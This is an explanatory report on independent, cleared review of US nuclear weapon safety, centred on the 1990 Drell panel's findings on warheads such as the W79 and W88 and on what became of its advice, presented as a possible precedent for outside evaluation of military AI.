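# Independent review of nuclear weapon safety as a precedent for cleared evaluation of military AI

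## What is reviewed in secret, and who reviews it?

The United States keeps the design and condition of its nuclear warheads secret, but it regularly asks people who do not run the warhead programmes to judge whether the weapons are safe and would work. Most of these reviewers are cleared outsiders, meaning people who have a security clearance but do not work for the programme under review. They read secret files and report to officials or to Congress, and some of their conclusions reach the public. The arrangement took much of its present form after 1988, when Congress created a safety board for the weapons plants. Military artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem because the public cannot examine a system that an armed force uses on secret data. The nuclear arrangement is one possible model for dealing with this problem.

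### The parts of a weapon

The four parts of a nuclear weapon that matter most for its safety are the pit, the high explosive, the arming system and the vehicle that carries the warhead. The pit is the plutonium core of the primary, the warhead's first stage. A shell of chemical high explosive surrounds the pit. When the arming system fires the explosive, the blast drives the pit inward and starts a nuclear chain reaction. In a two-stage warhead, energy from the primary then sets off the second stage.

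*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report, publicly describes how each part of a weapon behaves in an accident. Three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, wrote it after reviewing secret evidence. Conventional high explosive will probably detonate in a violent plane crash or fire, and the blast scatters the pit's plutonium even when no nuclear explosion follows. Insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, is far harder to set off. The panel put the impact speed that detonates it at 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. It holds about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier and bulkier for the same yield, which on a missile can mean shorter range or fewer warheads.

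Designers can also make the pit fire-resistant, so that it holds molten plutonium through several hours of an aircraft fuel fire at about 1,000°C. Such a pit may fail in the hotter flames of missile propellant, and it fails if the explosive around it detonates, so it is useful mainly in warheads that already have insensitive explosive. One class of missile propellant can also detonate, and a motor exploding near a warhead might set off the warhead's explosive. A safer composite propellant catches fire about as easily but is very hard, perhaps impossible, to detonate. The more dangerous propellant has about 4 per cent more specific impulse, a measure of how much push a rocket gets from its fuel, which gives the missile more range.

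Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, designed an arming system in 1972 that isolates the electrical parts needed for detonation. Power for arming and firing can reach them only through two switches called strong links. One closes when an operator enters a specific code, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as a particular trajectory or spin. Analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one in a thousand cases. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the official requirement for accidents. Extreme heat or crushing might defeat both together, so the designers added a weak link, a component such as a capacitor that the warhead needs in order to fire and that breaks under less stress than the strong links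 can bear.

### Safety, security, control and reliability

The House Armed Services Committee panel defined safety as preventing an unintended nuclear detonation or a release of radioactive material, both in ordinary handling and in accidents and fires. Security means keeping unauthorised people from physically reaching the weapon, for example with guards and fences. Control means preventing unauthorised use, even by someone who already has the weapon, for example with coded locks. Specialists call the three together surety. A weapon can have stronger security than control, or the reverse. The panel admired the security at the Navy's Trident submarine base in Georgia, but noted that although a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch, it was physically able to launch without an outside code.

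Reliability is the likelihood that a warhead works as designed when the president orders its use. It is distinct from safety and can conflict with it, because every device that blocks an accidental firing is another part that could fail during a deliberate one.

In 1968 the Defense Department set numerical safety standards for nuclear weapons. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's life in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. If the high explosive detonates at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. As of 1990 there was no numerical standard for the scattering of plutonium. The panel estimated that a detonation of one typical warhead's high explosive could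 contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire.

Nobody can verify such odds by testing. The panel called it physically impossible to confirm them for every contingency, because the systems are too complex to model in full and no one can foresee every accident. It asked for better data and for red teams, groups told to challenge a design or an assessment, and it accepted that how safe is safe enough is ultimately a matter of informed judgement. The answer therefore depends heavily on who makes that judgement and what information they have seen.

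### Who builds the weapons and who operates them

The Energy and Defense Departments share responsibility for US nuclear weapons. The Energy Department develops and builds the warheads, and it transports and maintains those in its custody. The Defense Department sets the military requirements and operates the missiles, submarines and aircraft. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within the Energy Department, carries out that department's work, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. NNSA relies on three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers the rest and fits the warhead to its delivery system. On the military side, US Strategic Command is responsible for targeting. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body, coordinates the two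 departments.

The Defense and Energy departments weigh safety slightly differently. A 1984 Defense Department directive, which the House Armed Services Committee panel reproduced in part, asked for maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", whereas Energy Department policy made public health and safety the paramount concern. Both departments required measures against accidental nuclear yield, deliberate unauthorised arming, inadvertent arming and lapses in security. In October 1990 the Energy Department's standards also included a requirement on plutonium dispersal, which the 1984 directive did not. A reviewer of a complete weapon system therefore has to deal with both departments, which hold different parts of the evidence and have different reasons to be satisfied with the weapon as it is.

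### The end of nuclear testing

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992. By its own count, it had conducted 1,054 by then, 928 of them at its Nevada site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A 1992 law began the pause and barred underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested. Several states have tested since, so the ban has lifted under the law's terms, but the United States still refrains under a voluntary moratorium that successive presidents have kept. The moratorium allows subcritical experiments, which produce no nuclear yield, and the United States had conducted 34 by May 2024. NNSA uses these experiments, along with computer models and other tools, in a programme called stockpile stewardship.

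A test in Nevada could once settle a dispute over whether a warhead would still work. Reviewers now have to rely on calculations, experiments on parts and records of old tests, and only people with clearances can follow the full argument. In 1995 the president also began to require a yearly assessment of the stockpile, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law.

President Trump put the moratorium in doubt in October and November 2025 by suggesting that testing could restart. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then described the tests as "noncritical explosions" that exercise the other parts of a weapon, the American Institute of Physics reported. In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether or how policy would change. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, had told Congress in writing that the country observed the moratorium and had judged its deployed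 weapons safe, secure and effective without explosive tests since 1992; the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* quotes his answer. The underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 was chemical, and NNSA (2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield tests.

### Restricted Data and the control of access

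Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, is called Restricted Data. It is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, and stays secret until the government removes it from the category. Most American government secrets, by contrast, become secret when an official classifies them under a presidential order. Congress has since added further protections for Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, a compilation of statutes, lists one section on preventing its inadvertent release and another that prohibits international inspections of the department's sites unless officials certify that the data will stay protected.

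A person needs a clearance to read this material, which the government grants after a background investigation. The Energy Department's clearance for the most sensitive weapon data is called Q. The holder of a clearance must also have a need-to-know, meaning that someone responsible for the information agrees that they need it for a particular task. A physicist cleared to work on one warhead is therefore not automatically allowed to read about another.

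This second condition largely explains why the agency under review usually controls its reviewers' access. The agency holds the files, runs the sites and employs the people who can explain both, and its officials commonly decide who needs to know what. They also tend to have a say in which parts of a finished report can be published.

Congress chose the members of the Drell panel, so the panel's authority came from outside the executive branch, but it still depended on the Department of Energy for access to classified information. Members of the House Armed Services Committee wrote to Drell in June 1990 to confirm his task, and left him, Foster and Townes to organise the review and decide what they needed. They enclosed a letter from the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, who promised his department's full cooperation and named one of its deputy assistant secretaries as the panel's point of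 contact. The department seems to have cooperated, since the panel was able to discuss individual weapon systems in a separate section, which it classified as Secret Restricted Data. But the committee members' letter gave the panel no power to demand a file if the department had refused one.

### Five kinds of reviewer

Five kinds of reviewer have done most of this work. The Drell panel was a temporary group that served Congress. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is a permanent independent agency that oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. The directors of the three laboratories assess the warheads every year and use red teams to challenge the assessments. JASON is an independent group of mostly academic scientists that studies technical questions, many of them secret, for the government. The National Academies, a private body that advises the government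 on science, convene a new committee for each study.

| Reviewer | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they may see | Does their advice bind? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drell panel, 1990 | House Armed Services Committee, with the Senate committee joining the request | Its report names no payer | Secret weapon data, official briefings, some military bases | No | A public report; one section and one appendix are secret |
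| DNFSB | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, through the board's own budget | Energy Department weapons sites, and the weapon data that its work there requires | No, but the Energy Secretary must respond | Recommendations, letters and site reports, without secret matter |
| Laboratory directors and their red teams | The contractors that run the laboratories choose the directors; the directors set up the red teams | NNSA, through the laboratory contracts | Detailed design, test and surveillance data on the warheads | No, but the two secretaries must pass the directors' reports on unaltered | Little; the assessments go to the president and Congress in secret |
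| JASON | Its existing members | The agency that asks for the study | What the sponsor opens for that study | No | A report or a summary, if the sponsor releases it |
| National Academies committee | The Academies | Usually the agency that sponsors the study | What the government opens to cleared members | No | A public report, sometimes with a classified annex (a secret part issued separately) |

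None of the five can order a change to a weapon. Their influence depends on who has to read their reports and whether anyone can soften the text first. The laboratory directors are well placed because, as GAO explains, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add their own conclusions but must send the directors' reports unaltered to the president, who must forward them to Congress. But the directors are also the least independent of the five, since they judge weapons that their own laboratories designed or engineered. JASON and the Academies are more independent and choose their own reviewers, but they usually rely on a sponsor for funding and files, and the sponsor often sets the question too. Only the safety board has both its own budget and a standing legal right to information, but its remit covers the plants and laboratories where people handle the weapons, not the safety of the warhead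 designs.

### What the equivalent for military AI would be

Cleared evaluation of military AI would give outsiders with security clearances access to the system the armed forces use: the model as adapted for secret work, the data and networks it connects to, and the tasks commanders intend for it. The evaluators would try to make it fail, judge whether it is safe and reliable enough for those tasks, report in full to officials who can act, and publish what secrecy allows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already tests advanced AI models, but access to a model does not by itself bring access to its classified uses. Nuclear review is a possible precedent because its practitioners have worked for decades under comparable conditions. A failure could be catastrophic, the agency that wants the weapon holds most of the evidence, and no practical number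 of trials can show that failure is rare enough. But the two cases differ greatly, because the nuclear stockpile has few warhead types, which change over years, and the government controls their designs, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and replace them within months.

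## What did the 1990 Drell panel find?

The Drell panel found that some American warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than the government had believed, and that about half the stockpile lacked the modern electrical safety system. Officials had known of some serious hazards for at least ten years but had not removed them. The panel called for safer parts in the weapons and stricter safety checks, including red teams, an independent advisory committee and a rule requiring a weapon's sponsors to show it is safe. It reported in December 1990, about six months after members of the House Armed Services Committee asked for its advice.

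### The disclosures of May 1990

On 23 May 1990 the *Washington Post* first reported safety problems in an artillery shell, a bomber missile and a submarine warhead. Officials had to answer questions the same day at a Senate hearing and at a NATO meeting in Brussels.

The artillery shell was the W79. Stars and Stripes (1990), a newspaper for the US armed forces, reported that shells in Europe could explode if something, perhaps a stray bullet, struck a sensitive spot hard. Calculations and underground tests had revealed no problem before production began in 1981, but a new analysis at Livermore, which had developed the shell, found one in 1988. Secret nuclear tests in December 1988 and February 1989 confirmed it. The risk of accidental nuclear yield exceeded the government's one-in-a-million limit. The Energy Department took some of the warheads back to its Pantex plant in Texas to add steel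 plating at the sensitive spots. The Pentagon decided not to reuse the design in a smaller shell, the W82, which delayed the W82's production by at least two years.

The bomber missile was the SRAM-A, whose W69 warhead lacked Sandia's modern arming system. Bombers carried it while on alert, ready to take off at short notice. The House Armed Services Committee panel feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber near the runway, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. Sandia had questioned the safety of aircraft weapons on quick-reaction alert in a letter that *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates to autumn 1974. *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the directors of all three weapons laboratories said at the Senate hearing that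 the missile should come off alert bombers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced its removal on 8 June, almost 16 years after the letter and 16 days after the newspaper reports.

Cheney publicly denied that the W79 had ever endangered American bases, and said that the submarine warhead, the W88, met all the current standards. The president received a less reassuring account in the Defense and Energy Departments' *Nuclear Weapons Surety Annual Report to The President* for 1989, which was secret at the time. The report said that the Energy Department "can no longer verify" that certain older weapons met the safety standards. It listed four weapon types, including the SRAM-A's warhead, whose response to some accidents nobody could predict. Officials wanted the SRAM-A removed, but expected no full replacement before 1998. So the government already knew of several of the hazards that the Drell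 panel would describe. The panel could add a judgement from people who did not have to defend the delay, in a form that Congress and the public could read.

In their June letter, the House committee members asked Drell, a physicist at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, to review the safety of certain warheads and consider whether the current standards were adequate. The other two panel members were John Foster, who had directed Livermore and later headed the Pentagon's research, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. Foster gave the panel inside knowledge of weapon design, but he had also led a laboratory that designed the weapons. The panel visited a submarine base and a bomber base. It had no opportunity to see the Army's nuclear weapons in the field, which is a gap because much of the alarm concerned artillery shells.

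### Two earlier warnings

Two official reviews had already complained that the government was neglecting known hazards. On 18 January 1985, President Reagan set up a seven-member task group on the management of the weapons programme, chaired by William Clark, a former judge (White House, 1985). The group called it "distressing" that the government had begun to modify weapons only in 1984, although the technical means to make the stockpile safer had existed since 1973. In July 1988, a review for the Energy Department led by Gordon Moe concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would stay unacceptably high until the department resolved the issues already raised.

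Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council on Clark's recommendation and gave it the duty to consider the safety of existing and proposed weapons. Clark's group had also asked for a presidential directive to guarantee that both departments kept their responsibility for surety. This request led to no direct action, although a 1988 directive restated that the departments shared that responsibility. Moe's review led to a safety committee under the council in autumn 1989. Moe had also wanted firmer leadership at the Energy Department, but the department had no permanent assistant secretary in charge of nuclear weapons for more than three years, until October 1990.

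The House Armed Services Committee panel started from these two reviews and agreed with their main complaints. It considered the new bodies useful but insufficient, partly because their members were serving officials and officers from the departments that built and operated the weapons. Such a committee can easily learn of a hazard and still accept it, because its members are also responsible for budgets, production schedules and military readiness.

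### The 1968 standards and the two strong links

The panel measured the stockpile against numerical standards that Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set out in 1968. They limit the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation to 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime in normal conditions and 1 in 10⁶ per accident. If the high explosive detonates at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in 10⁶. A warhead must stay in full working order through normal conditions, but in abnormal ones, such as a fire, it only has to stay safe.

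If a country had 20,000 warheads, for example, the lifetime standard would allow a one in 50,000 chance (20,000 × 1/10⁹) that any of them would ever detonate because of faulty parts in ordinary service.

Sandia designed its modern arming system with two strong links to meet the accident standard. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a journal extract from their report, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) wrote that one strong link fails to isolate the warhead in fewer than one in a thousand cases across a very broad range of accidents. Multiplying the two links' failure rates gives a chance of less than one in a million that both fail, but this is valid only if one link's failure does not affect the chance that the other fails.

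The chance that both switches fail rises quickly if the same fire or impact can damage both. Suppose that in accidents severe enough to defeat the first switch, the second also fails one time in ten. The combined chance is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. If the second always fails with the first, it adds no protection, and the chance is one in a thousand.

The weak link should break before the strong links do, so an accident bad enough to defeat both strong links should already have left the warhead unable to detonate. This protection depends on the order in which the parts fail, which engineers can test far more readily than a one-in-a-million event. The panel thought the system fairly simple and inexpensive, so it was hard to justify leaving any weapons without it.

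### Why earlier calculations understated the risk

Strong links block stray electricity, but they cannot protect a weapon if a bullet or a piece of a rocket motor sets off the high explosive directly. Whether such an impact would cause a nuclear yield depends on how the shock wave travels through the explosive and compresses the pit. Designers could test a few cases underground in Nevada and relied on computer models for the rest.

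Until the late 1980s those models were two-dimensional. They simulated a slice through the warhead and assumed that the same thing happened all the way around its axis. That works reasonably well for a weapon that fires as intended, because the explosive pushes on the pit evenly. But an accidental explosion may start at one spot on the side and send a shock unevenly across the warhead, which a two-dimensional model cannot represent.

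Supercomputers had meanwhile become more than a hundred times more powerful in speed and memory, and in the three years before the panel reported, laboratory scientists ran more realistic three-dimensional calculations. Drell and colleagues wrote that these showed the older models to be inadequate and in some cases misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously estimated. The panel discussed the specific warheads in the secret part of its report. The W79 may well have been one of them, since early calculations had cleared it before a new analysis in 1988 found a fault that nuclear tests then confirmed. The panel did not publicly link the W79 to this finding.

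The panel's most important technical finding was probably that the laboratories had studied the question with the best tools they had and, for some weapons, reached the wrong answer. The House Armed Services Committee panel warned that the three-dimensional models also depended on gross approximations, so the new results could contain errors. It wanted the government to keep two fully independent design teams that would compete and check each other, using both simulations and real tests, before the government chose one team's design.

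### How many weapons had the safer parts

At the beginning of 1990, 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern arming system, which Sandia had designed in 1972 and which first entered service in 1977. Almost half the weapons therefore still fell short of a standard that was 22 years old. Insensitive high explosive was in 25 per cent of the stockpile, and the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy told the president that only 10 per cent had fire-resistant pits.

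The main reason was that for years the government gave priority to funding new weapons, while the stockpile improvement programme modified old ones within a limited budget. Officials expected the new weapons to solve the problem and kept the old ones in the meantime. The SRAM-A shows the weakness of that policy. Officials wanted to retire it, but it stayed on alert bombers because its successor was late.

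Insensitive explosive was also harder to adopt because it takes up more room for the same energy. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended it for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the two departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless design or operational requirements ruled it out. This exception was fairly well justified for nuclear artillery, since a shell must fit a gun barrel 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide. It was much less justified for the Navy's new Trident missile, whose designers had a real choice of explosive.

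### The Trident II missile and its W88 warhead

The Trident II, or D5, is a 44-foot submarine missile designed to carry eight W88 warheads. To fit three rocket stages inside the submarine's hull, its designers put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it. The warheads contain conventional high explosive, and the motor burns a high-energy propellant that can detonate. The Navy also loads each missile into the submarine with its warheads already attached. This combination troubled Drell and colleagues, and the figures they published for explosives and propellants show why.

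| Measure | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive | High-energy propellant | Composite propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that detonates it (ounces) | About 0.001 | More than 4 | About 0.001 | More than 350 |
| Width below which a detonation dies out (inches) | About 0.1 | 0.5 | About 0.1 | More than 40 |
| Shock pressure that detonates it (kilobars) | 20 | 90 | 30 | No threshold established |
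| Specific impulse (seconds) | Does not apply | Does not apply | 270 | 260 |

By these measures, the third-stage propellant is nearly as easy to detonate as the explosive in the warheads around it. The composite alternative needs a charge of more than 350 ounces (about ten kilograms) to set it off, if it can detonate at all.

The panel considered an accident in which a mishap during the transport or loading of a missile detonates the third-stage motor. Fragments strike the sides of the warheads and detonate the high explosive in one of them, which scatters plutonium or, in the worst case, starts a nuclear reaction. Several fragments may hit the same warhead at once. The 1968 rule on accidental yield covers a detonation that begins at one point, so a warhead that meets the rule might respond differently when struck at several points.

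The probability of this accident is the chance that the motor detonates, multiplied by the chance that the explosive in a warhead then detonates. Analysts needed reasonable estimates of both, but the panel thought there was too little data for a credible judgement. It asked for further studies of whether, and how well, the missile and warhead met modern safety standards. Cheney had told reporters in May that the W88 did meet them. The panel did not call the weapon unsafe, but it clearly did not think the evidence justified his confidence.

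The Navy had reasons for its choice in 1983. It wanted the missile to have the longest possible range with a full load of eight warheads, because longer range lets submarines reach more targets or hide in a larger area of ocean. Officials also judged that insensitive explosive would add almost nothing to safety, since submarine bases are isolated and well protected. Drell and colleagues set out what the safer explosive would have cost. The Navy could have accepted one of three losses:

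- a modest cut in the yield of each warhead, with the same range and number of warheads
- a cut of perhaps 10 per cent in range, with the same yield and number of warheads
- seven warheads per missile instead of eight, with the same range and yield

Changing the propellant in the third stage alone would have reduced the maximum range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4 per cent.

The panel doubted that the 1983 reasoning still held. The Cold War was ending, and the next arms reduction talks might well cut the number of warheads on each missile. A Trident with fewer warheads could carry insensitive explosive, fire-resistant pits and the safer propellant and still fly further than the existing version. It was also a good time for a redesign, because W88 production had barely begun and had stopped after the Energy Department shut down Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made new pits.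 A simpler precaution against loading accidents was to put the missile in its launch tube first and attach the warheads afterwards.

The harm an accident would cause was as uncertain as its probability. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, describes a worst case at the Kings Bay base in Georgia, in which ten kilograms of plutonium drift towards Jacksonville, 55 kilometres away. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from 5 to 3,300, depending on factors such as the wind and how fast the particles settle. The range is so wide that the government could not judge from these figures alone how much a redesign was worth.

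The panel left open whether to keep producing the missile as designed or use the pause to make it safer. It called for an immediate national review of that question and said the review would need to be broader than its own. In *Nuclear weapons safety*, a later study of Trident, Harvey and Michalowski (1994) concluded that safer missiles and warheads would have only a minor effect on operations. They estimated that the changes would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests, which suggests that by then the case against a redesign rested more on money and testing than on the missile's range.

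### What the panel wanted changed in the weapons

The panel was firmer about weapons carried on aircraft. It wanted the modern arming system in every weapon in the stockpile, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. It saw no technical reason to delay. The panel did not think taking the SRAM-A off alert was enough, because the Air Force still held the missiles for use in war. In a severe crisis, crews would load them hurriedly and under great stress, when an accident is most likely.

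Transport also needed a consistent policy. The House Armed Services Committee panel found that vehicles carried nuclear weapons on more than a thousand trips a year, covering about a million miles. The Energy Department flew only warheads with insensitive explosive, but the Defense Department had no such rule.

The panel also asked the two departments to change how they chose new designs. The laboratories should first compete to produce the safest warhead physically possible, and the military should then decide whether it could accept the extra weight, lower yield or other penalties. The existing Defense Department directive called for as much safety as operational requirements allowed, which put the military requirements first. Under the panel's procedure, the departments could still choose range or yield over safety, but only after seeing how much safety they would give up.

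### Red teams and an advisory committee

The panel wanted each weapon system in the stockpile or under development to have a dedicated red team that would look for dangers the designers had overlooked or misjudged. The two departments would run the teams jointly. Sandia would lead the search for technical defects in the complete weapon, while Los Alamos and Livermore would each chair reviews of the other's designs. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body with its own scientists and military staff, would challenge how the services handled the weapons. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could sit on its red team.

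A team would normally take its concerns to the designers early enough for them to change the design. If the two sides could not agree, the team could go directly to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. This right of access was meant to correct a fault in the two existing joint groups that dealt with a weapon's safety. The service that would use the weapon chaired both groups, and most of their members reported to that service, so an officer who pressed an objection could damage his career. The panel found the same problem higher up, where a one-star admiral chaired the safety committee that followed Moe's review, even though some of its members had two stars.

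The red teams would still have been insiders in one respect, because their members would have come from laboratories that also depended on weapons work. A team from Los Alamos might hesitate to condemn a Livermore practice that its own laboratory shared. The panel seems to have accepted this because so few people understood warhead design, and nearly all of them worked for the laboratories or a few contractors.

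The House Armed Services Committee panel proposed a more independent body above the red teams, a joint advisory committee that would report directly to the two secretaries. Its members would be senior civilians and retired officers with long experience of nuclear surety. It would meet perhaps twice a year, and whenever an important issue arose. It would examine both departments' practices, oversee their reviews of particular weapons, and hear any serious dispute that the red teams could not settle. The panel compared it to the United Kingdom's Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee. Retired members would not be risking promotion and would have time for the subject, whereas the officials on the existing committee had many other duties and were usually not weapons experts.

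Several smaller recommendations were also meant to get bad news to people who could act on it. The panel recommended that the Energy Department's member chair the Nuclear Weapons Council whenever it discussed safety, because two of the three members came from the Defense Department. It wanted the laboratory directors to have a formal right to take exceptional matters straight to the secretaries of both departments. It also recommended that new officials take a course of about a month on nuclear weapons, because many of them had never seen a nuclear explosion and, in the panel's opinion, did not fully grasp what one was.

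### Who has to prove what

The panel's broadest recommendation was that, in any dispute, the weapon must be proven safe, and a lack of evidence that it is unsafe is not enough. Missing data would count as a safety concern, and officials would have to report it to the two secretaries before a weapon went ahead.

Nobody had shown that a loading accident would detonate a Trident II missile's W88 warhead, and under the old habit that was a reason to continue. The panel's rule would instead have required the Navy and the Energy Department to produce tests and analyses showing that the chance of a detonation was low enough, which they could not yet do in 1990.

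But the panel also admitted that nobody could confirm the official probabilities by measurement for every contingency. To be 95 per cent confident that an event happens less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials in a row without seeing it, because the number of clean trials required is roughly three divided by the probability. Showing that a single strong link fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 clean trials, which a laboratory can run on a switch. Getting from one in a thousand to one in a million requires assuming that the two links fail independently, and no number of tests on single switches can establish that.

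The service record could not show that the weapons met the safety standard either. No American nuclear weapon had ever produced a nuclear yield in an accident, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968, when the Air Force stopped flying bombers on airborne alert with nuclear weapons. The panel praised this record but warned against complacency about a system that had been both successful and lucky. Even a hundred accidents without a nuclear yield would show, at the same level of confidence, only that the chance per accident was below about 3 in 100, while the standard is one in a million.

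Proof therefore had to rest on evidence weaker than direct measurement. The panel asked for experiments on how components behave in fires and crashes, and for fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and trace every combination of failures that could cause it. Red teams would then look for combinations that the analysts had missed. The secretaries would still have to use judgement. The rule is hard to apply because the panel set no threshold for proof, so sponsors and critics can disagree about how much evidence is enough.

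The panel preferred to remove hazards altogether, so that less depended on estimating them. It suggested that designers study a hardened plutonium capsule that would stay physically apart from the high explosive until someone armed the weapon. An accidental explosion could then hardly compress the plutonium. This idea conflicted with the 1968 standards, which required a warhead's nuclear design to be safe against a one-point detonation without relying on a separate safing device. The panel recommended that the government re-examine that requirement, because the capsule's safety gain might outweigh any extra weight or loss of reliability.

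## What became of the Drell panel's advice, and who disagreed?

The Navy quickly took up one of the Drell panel's simplest suggestions and stopped loading Trident II missiles with their warheads attached. Most of the other hazards went away because the government retired the weapons as the Cold War ended. The main exception was the W88 warhead, which the government never redesigned and which still contains conventional high explosive. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, accepted most of the panel's account of the hazards but told Congress that a few nuclear tests would be enough to deal with them. Two later reviews examined the safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The government has released a censored report from the first, which ran from 1990 to 1992, but apparently nothing from the second, which Congress ordered for fiscal 2022.

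### What happened to the weapons

By July 1991, crews were attaching a Trident II's warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991) credited the panel with this change. The change needed no new parts or nuclear tests, which probably explains why it came within about seven months of the panel's report. But the warheads still surrounded the third-stage motor once the missile was aboard.

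The panel deserves less credit for the SRAM-A, because Cheney took that missile off alert bombers six months before the panel reported. The pressure came mainly from the laboratory directors, who had raised the safety of the arsenal at a House hearing on 27 February 1990. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told the Energy Secretary on 3 May that the committee had chosen its three physicists, almost three weeks before the newspaper reports. In a televised address on 27 September 1991, President Bush took all strategic bombers off alert and cancelled the SRAM II, which was meant to replace the SRAM-A. The Air Force retired the SRAM-A soon afterwards.

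The same address disposed of the artillery shells, since Bush ordered the withdrawal and destruction of all the Army's short-range nuclear weapons. The laboratories had by then dealt with the immediate danger. In a reply to Congress in 1990, Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, named three shells that did not fully meet the safety requirements: the W48, the W79 and the W82. He understood that interim measures had made them safe, and he thought a permanent repair would need no more nuclear tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, explained why shells were especially difficult. A narrow shell leaves little room for an effective implosion, so designers start with a plutonium core that is already closer to a runaway chain reaction. (CTB stands for comprehensive test ban, a ban on all nuclear test explosions.)

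The government had also retired or was retiring the seven older types of bomb that Kidder listed in July 1991 as lacking the full modern arming system, insensitive explosive or both. It had planned much of this before the panel reported. Kidder's 1990 reply already described most of the old weapons as due for retirement without replacement.

The panel had less success with its request for fire-resistant pits in every bomb and air-launched cruise missile. The air-launched cruise missile's warhead and four versions of the B61 bomb lacked them. Kidder called the job a major undertaking because workers would have to take apart a large number of weapons and fit each with a new pit. He expected each of the five types to need at least one nuclear test. Rocky Flats never resumed pit production and testing stopped in 1992, so the work was no longer feasible.

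The W88 troubled the panel most, and the panel asked for a national review of whether to keep producing its missile as designed. In 1990, Kidder already thought a replacement warhead unlikely. Bush announced in January 1992 that the country would stop making new warheads for submarine missiles, and the Navy kept the W88s it had. When NNSA began producing refurbished W88s in 2021, it replaced the ageing explosive with new conventional high explosive, without making the change the panel had wanted the government to consider.

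### What happened to the new review bodies

The two departments did create a committee very close to the one the panel proposed. In notices from the 1990s, the Defense Department announced closed meetings of a Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety, which advised both secretaries. Its name is nearly identical to the one the panel suggested, so the panel's report very likely prompted the committee's creation. Because the committee met in secret, its effect is hard to judge.

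A later body, the Defense Science Board's permanent task force on nuclear weapons surety, examined the Air Force's reforms since 2008 and found that they had corrected many of the deficiencies in the service's nuclear work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The board advises only the Defense Department, whereas the Drell panel wanted a committee that also answered to the Energy Secretary.

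It is not publicly known whether the departments ever formed a joint red team for each weapon. The laboratories now use their own red teams in the annual assessments, but the panel had wanted joint teams that included military specialists.

### Kidder's two reports

Kidder worked for Livermore, so he was not a cleared outsider, but he openly disagreed with the laboratory about testing. His 1987 report for Congress gave, according to von Hippel, the most detailed rebuttal of the claim that warheads would become unreliable without tests. Members of Congress who favoured a test ban therefore turned to him again when the safety problems became public.

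On 17 July 1990, Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent Kidder five questions. He asked whether the weapons were safe, whether their safety required more nuclear tests, and what could be done without testing. He also asked whether every weapon should have insensitive explosive, and whether making warheads more interchangeable between missiles would reduce the need for tests. Kidder answered within about two months, before the Drell panel had finished.

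Kidder's answer on safety was fairly reassuring. A warhead's high explosive had detonated in only two accidents, the bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968. More than half the weapons were designs at least 20 years old that lacked some important modern safety features. Kidder said this put them below modern standards but did not make them unsafe. The Drell panel was stricter and put the burden of proof on a weapon's sponsors.

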